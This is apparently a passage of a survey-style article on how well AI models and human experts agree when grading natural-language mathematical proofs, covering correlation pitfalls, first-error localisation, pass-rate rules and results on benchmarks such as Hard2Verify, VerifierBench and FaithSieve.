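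Two graders can agree on a verdict but give the proof different marks, a difference that comparing only verdicts would miss. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule under which a proof passes only if three inexpensive machine judgments all pass it. The rule disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, passing 45 that the human failed and failing 76 that the human passed. GPT-5.5 then reviewed 40 of the disputed proofs blind and agreed with the human's verdict on 22. In 15 of those 22 cases, GPT-5.5 and the human both failed a proof that the rule had passed. But GPT-5.5 gave these 15 proofs only 0 or 1 point, and its scores differed from the human's by 2.9 points on average.

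### Different standards of rigor

Some of those 40 disputes were about whether a proof at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A more capable reviewer can't settle that by reading more carefully, since both sides may already understand the proof fully. GPT-5.5 agreed with the machine judgments in 45% of the disputes, which suggests that many of the disputes didn't come from simple machine mistakes. This doesn't show that the human was wrong in those cases, because GPT-5.5 applies its own standard.

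Mathematicians disagree even over elementary proofs. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict after seeing a reason others gave for rejecting it. This is the clearest evidence that experts can disagree without anyone having missed something, although it concerns a single argument.

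The mark for a student's proof can also depend partly on what the grader thinks the student understood. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) found this in *How Mathematicians Assign Points to Student Proofs*, when they interviewed nine mathematicians as they marked. Graders know less about what a model understands, so they may disagree about whether it could have justified a skipped step, and give different marks to the same text.

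The gap between human and machine standards varies by field. In complex analysis, the experts in *QEDBENCH* often accepted proofs that left steps of standard calculations implicit, while some machine judges penalized them. On a scale from 0 to 1, xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs in this field 0.15 lower than the experts did on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower. In combinatorics, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.36 higher than the experts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max averaged 0.30 higher. Applying the same correction for strictness in both fields would make these judges better in one and worse in the other.

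Written instructions only partly control the standard that a grader applies. *QEDBENCH* tested GPT-5.2 Pro as a grader under two marking schemes, one that allowed standard graduate-level theorems and one that penalized advanced results used without derivation. The correlation with the experts' scores hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had marked under the more permissive scheme, but they still often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip the core of the argument. Both GPT-5.2 Pro and the experts may have had fixed ideas of what a proof needs.

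### Why a high correlation can hide large errors

Researchers often summarize a machine grader's performance by its correlation with human marks. Luong and colleagues' grader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 publicly available models, the models' average scores from this grader and from experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the study's 30 basic problems and 0.93 on its 30 advanced ones.

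Each of those averages combines 30 proofs, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel. A small calculation shows how much this helps. On the basic problems, the models' average human scores range from 11.9% to 89.0%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points out of 7. Suppose that a grader's errors on single proofs are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, which would make it nearly useless for marking one proof. Dividing by the square root of 30 leaves an error of about 0.55 points in each model's average. The expected correlation is then

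1.64 / √(1.64² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.95

This assumes errors are unrelated to a proof's true score, which can't be exactly true on a scale that stops at 0 and 7. It still shows that a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with large errors on individual proofs.

The 0.93 correlation on the advanced problems may also be inflated by two outliers. Twelve of the 14 models scored below 25%, while two versions of Gemini scored 37.6% and 65.7%. Two points so far from the rest can produce a high correlation even if the grader ranks the other twelve poorly. On a larger group of 170 internal systems, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87.

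Luong and colleagues also compared the human and machine marks for all 840 solutions in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each human category was paired with each machine category. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial progress", which are worth 0 and 1. Confusing them barely affects a model's average, but it matters to anyone asking whether the model made any progress. The automatic grader also sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions, and Luong and colleagues recommend that people check individual results.

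In 2025, the team separately tested models on grading single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines, and the figures were much lower. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right one of four score groups 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A version of Gemini Deep Think was right less often (50.2%) but had a lower average error (18.4%, against 20.2% for o3), so which model graded better depends on whether near misses get any credit.

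### When most scores are very high or very low

Correlations can mislead even for single proofs. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, point out that most model-written proofs either make no progress or are essentially complete, with few scores in between. A grader can therefore get a good correlation just by telling complete proofs from the rest.

Experts might give six of ten proofs a 0 and the other four a 7, while a machine gives the six a 3 and the four a 7. The machine's marks would have a correlation of 1 with the experts' marks, but they would be wrong by 1.8 points on average and within one point on only four proofs. Giving every proof a 0 would be within one point on six. If the collection also contained proofs worth 1, 2 and 3, and the machine gave them all a 3, its marks would not show which of those proofs had made more progress.

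Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs from recent olympiads without a reference solution. Its marks had a correlation of 0.665 with the human scores, but they were within one point of those scores only 31.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common score would have achieved 56%. The model's average error was 2.32 points, while always guessing the mean human score would have given an average error of 1.87. The model almost never gave less than 3, so its marks could do little to distinguish weak attempts from worthless ones.

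The team kept in this collection only about one in seven of the proofs marked zero, to make the scores more balanced. The full set had a larger share of zeros, so a grader that almost never gives less than 3 would have had a larger average error on it.

The team then gave the model reference solutions and had it group them by approach, pick the group closest to the proof, split that approach into its main steps, divide 7 points among the steps, and mark the proof against the resulting scheme. The share of marks within one point rose from 32% to 67% in the best version by this measure. The correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.79, so correlation alone would have understated the improvement. Averaging repeated marks from the simple grader brought no consistent benefit, as one would expect if its main problem was a consistent bias toward generous marks rather than random variation.

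Human graders find the middle of the scale difficult too. For a second collection of 90 proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 4, partly because they expected people to be less consistent on a scale from 0 to 7. They also note that the choice between 6 and 7 can depend on taste and the marking scheme. If a machine gives a 6 where a human gave a 7, the difference therefore isn't necessarily due to a mistake about the mathematics.

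### Average errors and pass rates

The mean absolute error avoids some of these problems because it is measured in points, but it depends heavily on which proofs the grader marks. ProofGrader's error was 0.926 on proofs by strong models of 2025 and 0.431 on 72 proofs by two much weaker models. Ma and colleagues explain that about 70% of the weaker models' proofs were worth 0, which made them easier to mark.

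The average human score for the 72 proofs was 0.85, so giving every proof a 0 would have produced an error of 0.85. ProofGrader did clearly better than that. DeepSeek-R1, with the same reference solutions and marking schemes, did barely better, with an error of 0.75. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did far worse, with an error of 2.46.

Such a baseline is also useful when scores are high. In *QEDBENCH*, GPT-5.2 Pro had a mean absolute error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.9 points out of 7, which is almost the same as ProofGrader's error. But the experts' average score was 0.795, so giving every proof full marks would have produced an error of only about 0.2. The similar errors therefore don't mean that the two graders are equally good.

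ProofGrader was within one point of the experts' score on 77.7% of the proofs, while the experts were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that two of them marked. The two figures are not fully comparable because ProofGrader was judged against a score that the experts could settle by discussion, whereas the experts' first marks were compared with each other.

An average bias near zero can also hide errors that matter for comparing models. A single run of o3, given the reference solution and marking scheme, scored proofs 0.008 points too low on average. But it scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.31 points too high. That favors Gemini by 0.68 points, about twice the difference between the two models' average expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as the grader, scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high.

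Graders might not favor proofs from their own model family in general. *QEDBENCH* found own-family effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on its scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the experts' scores and each grader's overall strictness. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

Two graders can have similar pass rates and still disagree about many individual proofs. The experts in *QEDBENCH* passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed, and failed 12.3% of those that they passed. At these rates, it would wrongly pass about 128 of every 1,000 proofs and wrongly fail about 83. It would therefore disagree with the experts on about 211 proofs, but most of these errors cancel in the pass rate, which differs from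 theirs by only 4.5 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate of 74.1% was further from the experts' figure than the other judge's, but its verdicts agreed with the experts' more often. It passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, or about 123 in the same batch of 1,000. Its pass rate implies that it would also fail about 59 that they passed, for a total of about 182 disagreements.

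## Comparing the two judgments on the same proofs

A first-error index determines the verdict, so two graders who give the same index always give the same verdict. But two graders may both reject a proof and blame different steps. So on any set of proofs, raw agreement on the index cannot be higher than raw agreement on the verdict.

### An example with 100 proofs

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 proofs, each with ten steps. Both accept 40 of them. Both reject another 50, and they name the same step in 30 of those. They disagree on the last 10, with each grader accepting five that the other rejects. They agree on the verdict for 90 proofs and on the step index for 70, counting the 40 that both accept.

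Chance agreement also differs between the verdict and the index. Each grader accepts 45 proofs and rejects 55, so chance agreement on the verdict is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. If each grader's first errors are spread evenly across the ten steps, each step is the first error in 5.5% of the proofs, and chance agreement on the index is only 0.45² + 10 × 0.055², or about 0.233. Cohen's kappa is then about 0.80 for the verdict and 0.61 for the index.

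Kappa can be higher for the first-error step than for the verdict, even when raw agreement is lower. Suppose two graders each reject 180 of 200 proofs and agree on 85% of the verdicts, with 165 shared rejections and 5 shared acceptances. Kappa for the verdicts is only 0.17. If the graders name the same step in 120 of the 165 proofs they both reject, raw agreement on the step falls to 62.5%, but kappa rises to about 0.59, assuming each grader's first errors are spread evenly across ten steps. This happens because graders who reject most proofs are much less likely to agree by chance on one of ten steps than on "invalid".

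Raw agreement on the index also depends on how many of the proofs are valid. The graders in the first example chose the same step for 60% of the proofs that both rejected. If they had both accepted 80 proofs and both rejected 20, with the same 60% agreement on the rejected proofs, overall agreement would have been 92%. Agreement among the proofs that both graders reject is more useful for questions about locating errors.

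Agreement on a score from 0 to 7 can be higher or lower than agreement on the index of the first error, because neither determines the other. Two graders may both place the first error at step 2 but give scores of 5 and 2 because they disagree about how serious it is. Two others may both give a 5 after marking different steps as the first error.

### People who gave both judgments

The audit by Fang and colleagues is the clearest case of the same people giving both judgments. Its two experts agreed on 89.4% of the verdicts, and when both rejected an answer, they chose the same step 52.8% of the time. If each accepted about 48% of the answers, roughly the rate in the full audit, they agreed on the index for about two-thirds of all the answers, counting those both accepted. The 89.4% and two-thirds are close to the 90% and 70% in the invented example.

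*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives both a score and a kind of step label for the same proofs. A panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists marked 50 proofs and recorded whether each of three steps from an outline of the reference solution was present. The panel divided the proofs among its members, so the published agreement is between the medalists and machine judges. The two groups agreed on whether the problem was solved for 48 of the 50 proofs, on whether a step was present in 140 of 150 cases, and on the exact score for only 30 proofs.

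In all 20 disagreements about the score, the machine gave the lower mark. Of the 24 proofs that it scored 5 or 6, the medalists scored 18 higher. People and machines agreed far more often about the steps than about the score in this study, whereas Fang's experts agreed less about the step than about the verdict. But finding an expected step is a different task from finding an error, and a proof that uses another method may be complete without any of the three steps.

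The experts in *QEDBENCH* also gave both judgments, so a similar comparison between a score and error locations could be made with their work.

### Converting step labels into a verdict

To get a verdict from a full set of step labels, Pandit and colleagues count a response as wrong if any step is wrong. With perfect labels, this rule gives the strict verdict. With imperfect labels, each correct step is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects a valid proof of *n* steps with probability

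1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, the verifier rejects about 17% of valid nine-step proofs and 33% of valid twenty-step proofs. Splitting each of the nine steps in two would raise the 17% to about 30% if the rate per step stayed the same, even though the mathematics would be unchanged.

Real false alarms are probably not independent. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' collection of 200 responses, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5.65% of correct steps. At the average of 9.3 steps per response, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would reject about 41% of valid responses. It rejected 6 of 42, or 14%, which the formula would predict from a rate of about 1.7% per step.

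The difference has two likely causes. Several false alarms may fall in the same proof and cause only one wrong verdict. Many may also occur in flawed proofs, where a verifier that has found a real error may reject a later step that doesn't depend on that error. Those alarms lower the score for steps but leave the verdict correct.

Missed errors also tend to cluster in the same responses. The 158 flawed responses contain about five incorrect steps each, partly because Pandit and colleagues also count steps that build on an earlier error. GPT-5 missed 21% of the incorrect steps. If its misses were independent, it would accept fewer than one in 2,000 responses with five incorrect steps, but it accepted 10 of the 158. A verifier that misses the original error is likely to accept the steps that build on it, so it may have only one real chance to catch the mistake in a response with five incorrect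 steps.

### Repeated reviews and a softer rule

Some teams also apply the one-alarm rule to repeated reviews. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, check the Hard2Verify responses up to eight times. They rejected a step if any run rejected it, and a response if any step failed. Eight runs on a nine-step proof make 72 step checks. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, this rule would reject 77% of valid nine-step proofs.

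How many valid proofs this rule rejects depends on whether the reviews make the same mistakes. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones. When a proof had to pass eight reviews, the verifier accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of flawed ones. If its false alarms had been independent, it would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs, so it evidently objected to many of the same valid proofs each time. The test had only 94 proofs, but the extra reviews caught more flawed proofs while rejecting few additional valid ones.

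The rule worked less well for the verifier that Fang and colleagues tested. An estimated 7.8% of answers drew an objection from exactly one of its eight reviews, and experts accepted 68.4% of those answers. The published rates imply that accepting these answers would have raised agreement with the experts from about 86% to 89%, but would also have let through additional flawed answers, a little over 2% of the total. Someone who wants to cite a proof may prefer the stricter rule despite its lower agreement with experts.

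Barkallah and colleagues also tried a less mechanical way to convert local errors into a judgment. A model first rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and checks each module separately. In another call, the model takes all the error reports and a description of how strict to be, and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faulty steps. This lets the user ignore a typo that would fail the proof under the one-bad-step rule, but the result depends on another model judgment about which errors matter.

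### Converting a score into a verdict

Turning a score into a verdict requires a passing mark. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus pass proofs worth at least 5 out of 7, while *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* sets the passing mark at 6. A proof worth 5 is therefore valid under the first rule and invalid under the second, even if every grader agrees on the score.

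Combining several verdicts requires choosing a rule. When all three of that study's inexpensive models had to pass a proof, 85.5% of the passes matched the human verdict, but this rule passed only 77.7% of the proofs that the human passed. A majority vote passed 91.2% of those proofs, but only 74.4% of its passes matched the human verdict. Overall agreement with the human verdicts was 87.9% for the unanimous rule and 86.3% for the majority vote, so the choice of rule mostly affected whether the mistakes were wrong passes or wrong rejections.

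Converting scores to verdicts can also change which grader looks better. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, matched the human verdict on 80.1% of the proofs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched it on 87.3%. But their scores had similar rank correlations with the human scores, 0.74 for Gemma and 0.73 for DeepSeek. Gemma's scores were too high near the passing mark, which harmed its verdicts much more than its ranking.

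### Why an index cannot become a score

Consider two attempts to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd positive integer *n*. Both write *n* = 2*k* + 1, with *k* ≥ 0, in step 0 and factor *n*³ − *n* as 4*k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) in step 1.

In step 2, the first author wrongly states that any number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24. The author then shows that *k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) is six times a sum of squares and uses the false rule to finish the proof. The second author checks that *k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) is divisible by 6 for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, concludes in step 2 that this holds for every *k*, and uses that conclusion to finish the proof.

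A grader who marks the false rule where the author states it will give both proofs a first-error index of 2. But correcting one line repairs the first proof, while the second has no general argument for divisibility by 6, which is the main part of the problem. A grader might give the first proof 5 points and the second 1. A formula that uses only the index, or the share of steps before it, would give both proofs the same mark.

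### Results on Hard2Verify

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: judging every step, judging the whole response and finding the first error. They derived the verdicts on whole responses from the step labels. They asked the verifiers directly for the first error, and for most verifiers they also derived it from the step labels. The table gives balanced F1 for some of these verifiers.

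| Verifier | Whole response | All steps | First error, asked directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| o4-mini | 81.7 | 68.1 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

The last column can't exceed the first, because both use the same labels and correctly locating the error is a stricter requirement than correctly rejecting the response. The size of the gap depends on the verifier. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, are 6 points apart on whole responses but 18 points apart on the first error from step labels.

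*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates three mistakes: accepting a flawed solution, rejecting a valid one, and rejecting a flawed one but misplacing its first error. Scoring only the verdict detects the first two. The published percentages for GPT-5's step labels correspond to 10 flawed solutions accepted, 6 valid ones rejected, and 41 flawed ones rejected at the wrong step. Scoring only the verdict would therefore miss 41 of GPT-5's 57 mistakes.

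Pandit and colleagues compared asking a model directly for the first error with having it label every step and deriving the first error from those labels. Labeling every step helped 12 of the 23 models and hurt the other 11. They suggest that it makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps models that are capable of judging the steps. The detailed results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro improved for a different reason, which is that it rejected fewer valid responses. When asked directly for the first error, it accepted only 22 of 42 valid responses and located the error in 83 of 158 flawed ones. When it labeled every step, it accepted 34 of the valid responses and located the error in 81 of the flawed ones.

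Gemini's whole gain therefore came from fewer false alarms. GPT-5 improved in both ways, accepting 36 valid responses instead of 33 and locating 107 errors instead of 99. Asking a model to find the first incorrect step may lead it to expect one, even when the instructions allow it to answer −1, so a low score on the direct question may reflect the wording of the task as well as difficulty in finding errors.

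### Verifiers that accept too much

Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify usually failed by accepting nearly everything. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of correct steps but rejected only 10% of incorrect ones. When asked for the first error, it found 2 of 158. Plain accuracy would partly hide this, because a verifier that accepted every step would score 58%, the share of steps that are correct.

Pandit and colleagues looked closely at another open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. In one response, the author proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. In another, the author omitted a case when applying a theorem about how multiples of an irrational number spread out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Neither step contains an obvious miscalculation, so the verifier had to check whether the author had proved enough.

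More reasoning helped with these failures, but repeated quick judgments did not. The step score of gpt-oss-120B, a larger open OpenAI model, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgments by gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. Voting removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help when a model overlooks the same error in most of its judgments.

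A process reward model can look too lenient on steps and too harsh on whole responses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of correct steps but also 78% of incorrect ones. When one low step score was enough to reject a response, it rejected 44% of valid responses. That figure is imprecise, because the percentages imply that the test included only 18 valid responses. But a higher rejection rate is expected under this rule, since wrongly scoring any one step low is enough to reject a valid response.

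The same effect can separate two verifiers with almost identical step scores. UniversalPRM-7B and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.3 and 60.4 on steps, but 41.5 and 73.4 on whole responses. UniversalPRM-7B accepted 80% of correct steps, while Claude accepted 97.5%. A response has about nine steps, so this difference affects the verdict on a response much more than the judgment of an average step. UniversalPRM-7B was tested on fewer responses, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

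### Requiring the right reason on VerifierBench

Kong and colleagues' VerifierBench, from July 2026, contains 888 annotated proofs. A verifier writes an assessment of each proof and lists the errors it finds. One score uses only the verifier's verdict, while the other also compares the location of each listed error and the reason given for it with the experts' annotations.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with location and reason |
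|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The stricter score lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9.0 points across all 11 verifiers. It also moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, a difference too small to establish which is better.

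The 9-point drop understates how often a correct rejection has a wrong explanation, because Kong and colleagues give partial marks for explanations. A verifier gets full credit for finding every relevant error without a material false alarm, and 0.75 for finding the main error with some omissions or minor false alarms. It still gets 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof but misses the first fatal error, and gets zero only for a wrong verdict.

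GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 credit for each flawed proof it rejected, but this average doesn't show how often it found the fatal error. It could have earned 0.75 every time, or full credit for half the rejections and 0.5 for the other half. If the weakest explanations received no credit, its balanced F1 could be anywhere from about 50 to the reported 64.9, depending on the mixture.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern. It rejected only 38% of flawed proofs but scored about 0.92 per rejection, so it usually gave a good reason when it objected. A reader could take its objections seriously, but its acceptance was weak evidence that a proof was correct.

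OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grades how well each explanation matches the experts' annotations. It was one of the weaker verifiers in the test, but comparing an explanation with an expert's answer is easier than finding the error, and its grades matched human assessments in 96.7% of cases. It also graded its own explanations, so its score as a verifier deserves some extra caution.

### Verifiers that reject too much

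GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs on VerifierBench, almost all because it was too strict. In one example from Kong and colleagues, it rejected a stability argument that used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Despite this strictness, it also accepted 112 flawed proofs. Two-thirds of the errors it missed were errors of reasoning, mostly unjustified leaps.

GPT-5.5's strictness was worse on harder mathematics. On 91 proofs from doctoral qualifying exams, it accepted only 53% of the valid ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99%. On the flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 64% and Gemini 41% when they also had to identify where the error was and why it was wrong. Their balanced F1 scores, 58.5 and 58.0, are too close to show this difference. Someone using GPT-5.5 would have to recover many valid proofs it had rejected, while someone using Gemini would have to look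 for errors in the proofs it had accepted.

By contrast, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs on VerifierBench but accepted 251 flawed ones. Stricter instructions may bring a lenient verifier closer to GPT-5.5's strictness without making it better at telling an acceptable omission from a real gap.

### Proofs with only recoverable errors

VerifierBench counts a proof with only recoverable errors as incorrect, and this rule can decide which verifier appears better. Suppose that of 100 proofs, 40 have no errors, 20 have only recoverable errors and 40 have fatal errors. One verifier rejects only the proofs with fatal errors, and another rejects every proof with an error. The rule makes the second verifier appear better, although both work as designed.

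Under the VerifierBench rule, the first verifier accepts all 40 correct proofs but rejects only 40 of the 60 incorrect ones, for a balanced F1 of 80. The second scores 100. If proofs with only recoverable errors counted as valid, the scores would be reversed.

Some of the missed errors on VerifierBench look minor. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, Kong and colleagues classify 11 as having citation errors, where the author cites the wrong earlier step or lemma for a correct mathematical statement. In one, step 5 cites step 4 for an equality that the author derived in steps 2 and 3. A mathematician who accepted such a proof and corrected the reference would not have made the same mistake as one who accepted a proof with a fatal gap.

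The rule doesn't explain GPT-5.5's overly strict rejections, since the experts found no error of either kind in those 95 proofs. If anything, it favors strict verifiers by rewarding them for rejecting proofs with small slips.

The rule is defensible for finding everything that needs correcting before publication, but poorly suited to deciding whether an argument works. Fang and colleagues' experts instead accept defects of style or notation but reject incorrect calculations, even though a minor algebraic slip could count as recoverable on VerifierBench. A notation slip would therefore receive different verdicts under the two protocols, while a small miscalculation could fail both.

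VerifierBench already has separate fields for fatal and recoverable errors, so researchers could report two results from the same annotations. The first would count a proof as valid if it had no fatal error, and the second would measure how many recoverable errors the verifier found. A verifier that did not flag a harmless slip would lose credit only on the second.

### Newer models on both tasks

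In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the Hard2Verify step test with GPT-5.4 and the original instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8 a year earlier. With the team's own instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

The scores for Gemini don't show a decline from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1, because Wang and colleagues ask the model for a list of defects and count a step as wrong if the model links it to a defect rated minor or worse. A model that lists only the original error may leave out later steps that depend on it, which Hard2Verify also counts as incorrect. That might help explain why Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the incorrect steps even though 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. These results cover only steps, so they don't show whether verdicts on whole responses changed.

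*FaithSieve* tests newer models on both the verdict and the first error, using proofs written by GPT-4o. The table sorts the mistakes GPT-5.4 made when asked directly for the first error, and adds results from GPT-5's step labels on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier and proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected at the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 200 Hard2Verify responses | 10 | 6 | 41 |
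| GPT-5.4, 350 olympiad proofs | 8 | 33 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4, 200 university proofs | 4 | 22 | 24 |

GPT-5.4 missed few flawed proofs, but it chose the wrong step in 30% of its correct rejections on the olympiad set and 36% on the university set. Its balanced F1 on the olympiad proofs was about 86 for the verdict and 73 for locating the first error, compared with about 88 and 70 on the university proofs. These results can't be compared directly with GPT-5's because the proofs and instructions were different, but locating the error was clearly still harder than rejecting the proof.

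Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had almost the same verdict accuracy on the university proofs, at 77.5% and 77.0%. When they also had to locate the first error correctly, Gemini scored 70.0% and Opus 64.5%. Asking GPT-5.4 five times and combining the answers changed little. Its accuracy in locating the first error rose from 75.0% to 76.0%, and its verdict accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.5%.

The full FaithSieve system, which adds formal checks to GPT-5.4, cut rejections of valid olympiad proofs from 33 to 14 and wrong error locations from 56 to 43. It still accepted 8 flawed proofs. Its verdicts therefore improved only because it rejected fewer valid proofs, which a test containing only flawed proofs would not show.

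## What each judgment shows about a model's reasoning

Researchers also use judgments of proofs to learn about the models that wrote them, though these judgments are easy to misread. Step labels can show that a model reached a true conclusion through faulty steps, while a whole-proof mark can show that a series of true statements doesn't prove the claim.

### Errors behind correct answers

Step labels show how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. The oldest figures below come from the 2024 collection by Zheng and colleagues. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for right answers. The newest figures come from physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

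| Source | Problems | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K (grade school) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH (competition) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |
| Guo and colleagues | High-school olympiad problems from an online forum | 22 of 52 (42.3%) |
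| Guo and colleagues | Preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad | 24 of 52 (46.2%) |
| Guo and colleagues | International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | 24 of 154 (15.6%) |

Every model in the 2024 collection made more of these errors on harder problems, and no model was much worse than the others. In the 2025 study, the two models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the graders accepted the reasoning for only 39.7%. The sample of International Mathematical Olympiad solutions was small, but all 13 failed. If half of such solutions were sound, this result would happen only about once in 8,000 tries.

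The lower figure for 2026 is not clear evidence of progress. The subject is different, and Yeadon's team counts a missing justification as an error only if the claim is false, whereas Guo and colleagues also reject logical gaps and unjustified conclusions.

Most of the 24 errors in the physics solutions were also harmless. Eight were in abandoned attempts or were corrected before the conclusion, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The answer was correct because the added mass also lowers the frequency.

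A model can also make a mistake and still reach the right answer by coincidence. The grading instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describe a problem that asks for the sum of two numbers. The model finds the wrong pair, but its sum matches that of the correct pair, since 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps to a correct answer that doesn't follow from the preceding work. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and on the next line writes the correct answer, *x* = 73.

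A count of "lucky guesses" depends heavily on how researchers define one. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, apply the term to 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) because they scored 3 or less out of 10 for reasoning. A model labeled the steps, and the score includes penalties for early errors and unusual length. A low score doesn't have to mean that the model being tested guessed. If a problem has a reference length of five steps, a ten-step solution in which only the first step is wrong gets 9 points for its valid steps, loses 5 for the early error and 3 for its length, and ends with 1.

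### Where errors occur

A proof can have its first error at step 5 only if steps 0 to 4 are sound. To compare the risk at different steps, researchers therefore need a rate, which statisticians who study survival times call the hazard:

hazard at step *k* = (first errors at step *k*) / (proofs that reach step *k* without an error)

The table covers 100 hypothetical proofs of five steps each, with a constant hazard of 20%, meaning that each step has a 20% chance of being wrong if all earlier steps are correct. The fourth column counts every step after an error as incorrect, on the assumption that these steps all depend on the error.

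| Step | Proofs still free of errors on arrival | First errors | All incorrect steps | Hazard | Hazard from flawed proofs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 80 | 16 | 36 | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 64 | 12.8 | 48.8 | 20% | 41% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 59.0 | 20% | 56% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 8.2 | 67.2 | 20% | 100% |

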